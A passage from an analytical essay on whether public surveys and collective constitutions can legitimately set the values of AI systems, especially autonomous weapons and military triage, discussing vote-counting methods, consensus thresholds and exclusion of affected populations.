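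| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Replies from a chatbot | None reported |
| In the Moment | Military medical staff | Whom to treat first | No |
| ASIMOV | Pentagon principles, laws of war and expert advisers | Autonomous weapons | Yes, but not to the public |

The one project about lethal force takes its values from official documents, not from a survey. This has some advantages, because the laws of war protect foreigners and do not change with the wording of a question. But the Pentagon's five principles mostly concern how carefully people build and use a weapon. A weapon could get top grades on all of them and still do what many respondents think no machine should ever do. DARPA's outside advisers on ethics and law could raise this objection, but a benchmark for grading autonomous weapons is not designed to address it.

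### What a choice leaves out

*ALIGN* (2025) shows how easily an AI system can take on a value that may be wrong. In one of its medical scenarios, a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An ordinary language model treats the thief first. When the researchers set the same kind of model to give weight to "moral desert", it treats the other patient first, citing his greater "moral merit". Many people might approve of that, but the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

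*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) set a model's values without elaborate training, mainly by describing the desired attribute in the model's instructions, and introduced a set of triage scenarios for this purpose. An army could use the same technique to give a system almost any value, so a system following a value is no evidence that the value is good.

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* quotes a similar point from the philosophers Jenkins and Purves, who warn that many things influence what the public thinks and that not all of them have a bearing on what is morally true. One reply, which Huang and colleagues take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, is that developers need principles that people widely consider fair and a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and need not find the true moral theory.

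This is a good reply for a chatbot, whose users can take part in the process and live with the results, but it is much weaker for weapons. Even a fair vote in one country on when a drone may attack people in another is fair only to the voters, because the people who could be attacked have no say.

Survey choices also leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a preference captures the result of moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so deep moral disagreements look like differences in taste. In the drone experiment, one respondent rejects the autonomous drone because she thinks it will hit children, and another because he thinks no machine should kill. Their answers are identical as training data, so a system that learned only from their choices could not tell that she would change her answer if the drone improved and he wouldn't.

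Developers can reduce this problem by asking participants to explain their answers, as OpenAI did when participants ranked replies, but the explanations help only if someone uses them. A researcher who turns "it might hit children" into "prefer the remote-controlled drone" loses the reason again.

### Opinions about governments, instructions for machines

A person who says that machines should never decide to kill is usually telling a government what to build or buy, not how an existing weapon should behave. If engineers build the weapon anyway and program it to kill less readily, they have replaced her opinion with a different one.

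Turning an opinion into a training instruction can unintentionally change its meaning. In the method that Huang and colleagues used, a model learns by comparing pairs of responses, so they had to rewrite statements as comparisons. They changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful", which does little harm. But if they had rewritten "AI should never help choose people to kill" as "Choose the response that helps least in choosing people to kill", an absolute prohibition would have become a preference for less help. The model would have to prefer one response even if both named a target.

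*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role rather than match anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. People already hold human professionals to such standards. A good soldier, for example, follows rules that lawyers, commanders and governments have worked out over a long time, not whatever the latest poll supports.

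The idea of a role makes the survey question clearer, because respondents can say whether machines should ever have the role of choosing whom to kill. Their opinions are still needed, since somebody has to represent them in the negotiation. The idea may also require too much, because it is hard to imagine an army reaching agreement with the people it might attack. If the standards depend on that agreement, there may be no acceptable standards for an autonomous weapon. Campaigners against these weapons would welcome that conclusion, but an army would probably leave the other side out of the negotiation.

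In a passage of the 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its model that guessing what someone would choose after reflection is not the same as having that person's decision. OpenAI was thinking of cases like an angry email that the user may regret sending, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a weapon trained to predict public approval. Even a very good prediction that most citizens would approve of a strike is not their permission, and they have no chance to correct the prediction before someone dies.

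### How to count people who disagree

Suppose 40% of people want the "never" rule, 25% want the accuracy rule, and 35% want no restriction, and that everyone at either extreme prefers the accuracy rule to the opposite extreme. If the developer picks the most popular first choice, "never" wins. If she compares the rules two at a time, the accuracy rule beats "never" by 60% to 40% and no restriction by 65% to 35%. The same preferences therefore lead to different weapon behavior depending on how the developer counts them.

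The group-aware method avoids picking a side by requiring broad agreement, but this biases it against some very popular opinions. In ITIF's 2026 poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans said that a human should always make the final decision on lethal force. If the two parties were the groups, that position, one of the most popular in the debate, would score 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, below the 0.723 that a statement needed to enter the public's constitution. The comparison is rough, because the software forms groups from votes, not parties. But the cut-off came from the length of Anthropic's existing list, not from a view about how much agreement is enough.

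When a principle lacks the consensus needed for adoption, the model still follows the developer's other rules or its existing tendencies. Requiring consensus therefore favours whoever sets those defaults, especially on disputed subjects such as lethal force.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution involved "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little unfair, because a statement needed more than a bare majority and a large group could block it alone. But the objection holds for small or scattered minorities. If 3% of participants had a strong reason to oppose a statement but otherwise voted like everyone else, they would lower its score by only a few hundredths.

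Developers can fairly answer that they have to combine opinions somehow. Consulting nobody is also a way of counting opinions, because it leaves the decision to their own staff and gives almost everyone no vote. Disagreement is therefore a reason to publish the results under several methods of counting and to be suspicious of any rule that wins under only one, but not a reason to ignore the public.

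### People at risk and decisions already made

Huang and colleagues point out that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. But their project included nobody outside the United States, OpenAI required participants to read English, and DARPA's researchers asked medics, not the wounded, who should be treated first. People left out of decisions about a chatbot may still be users who can complain or switch to another product, while someone under a drone has neither option.

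Adding a few hundred people from places at risk to a survey of thousands would barely change a simple majority. A developer could instead treat them as a separate group in the group-aware method, so that no principle could pass unless most of them agreed. They could then block rules, but not decide whether the weapon exists. If they rejected every rule that allowed it to attack, the developer would have to treat that as a refusal and not substitute its own default.

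Whether survey results can set the values of an AI system depends on whether the developer consults the public before deciding to build it. The Australians who designed a submarine and a bomber on a budget could not choose to build neither. A contractor could easily run a similar exercise and advertise a targeting system as "shaped by the public" when the public had shaped only its video recorder and batteries. Readers might reasonably think the public had approved the weapon.

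OpenAI's exercise gives some protection against this kind of misuse. The company published its data, admitted that it had rejected some proposals and listed doubts about the legitimacy of its process. But its staff chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to adopt, and they did not check the final proposals with the participants. Outsiders can search the data for disagreements the company missed, but not for opinions on subjects it never raised.

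A developer has no need to survey people about supplying its model for autonomous weapons if it would supply the model whatever they answered. To show that its survey matters, it could say in advance which decisions are still open and what result would change each one. For example, it could promise not to supply the model for autonomous weapons unless most people in every group accepted that use after hearing the arguments on both sides.
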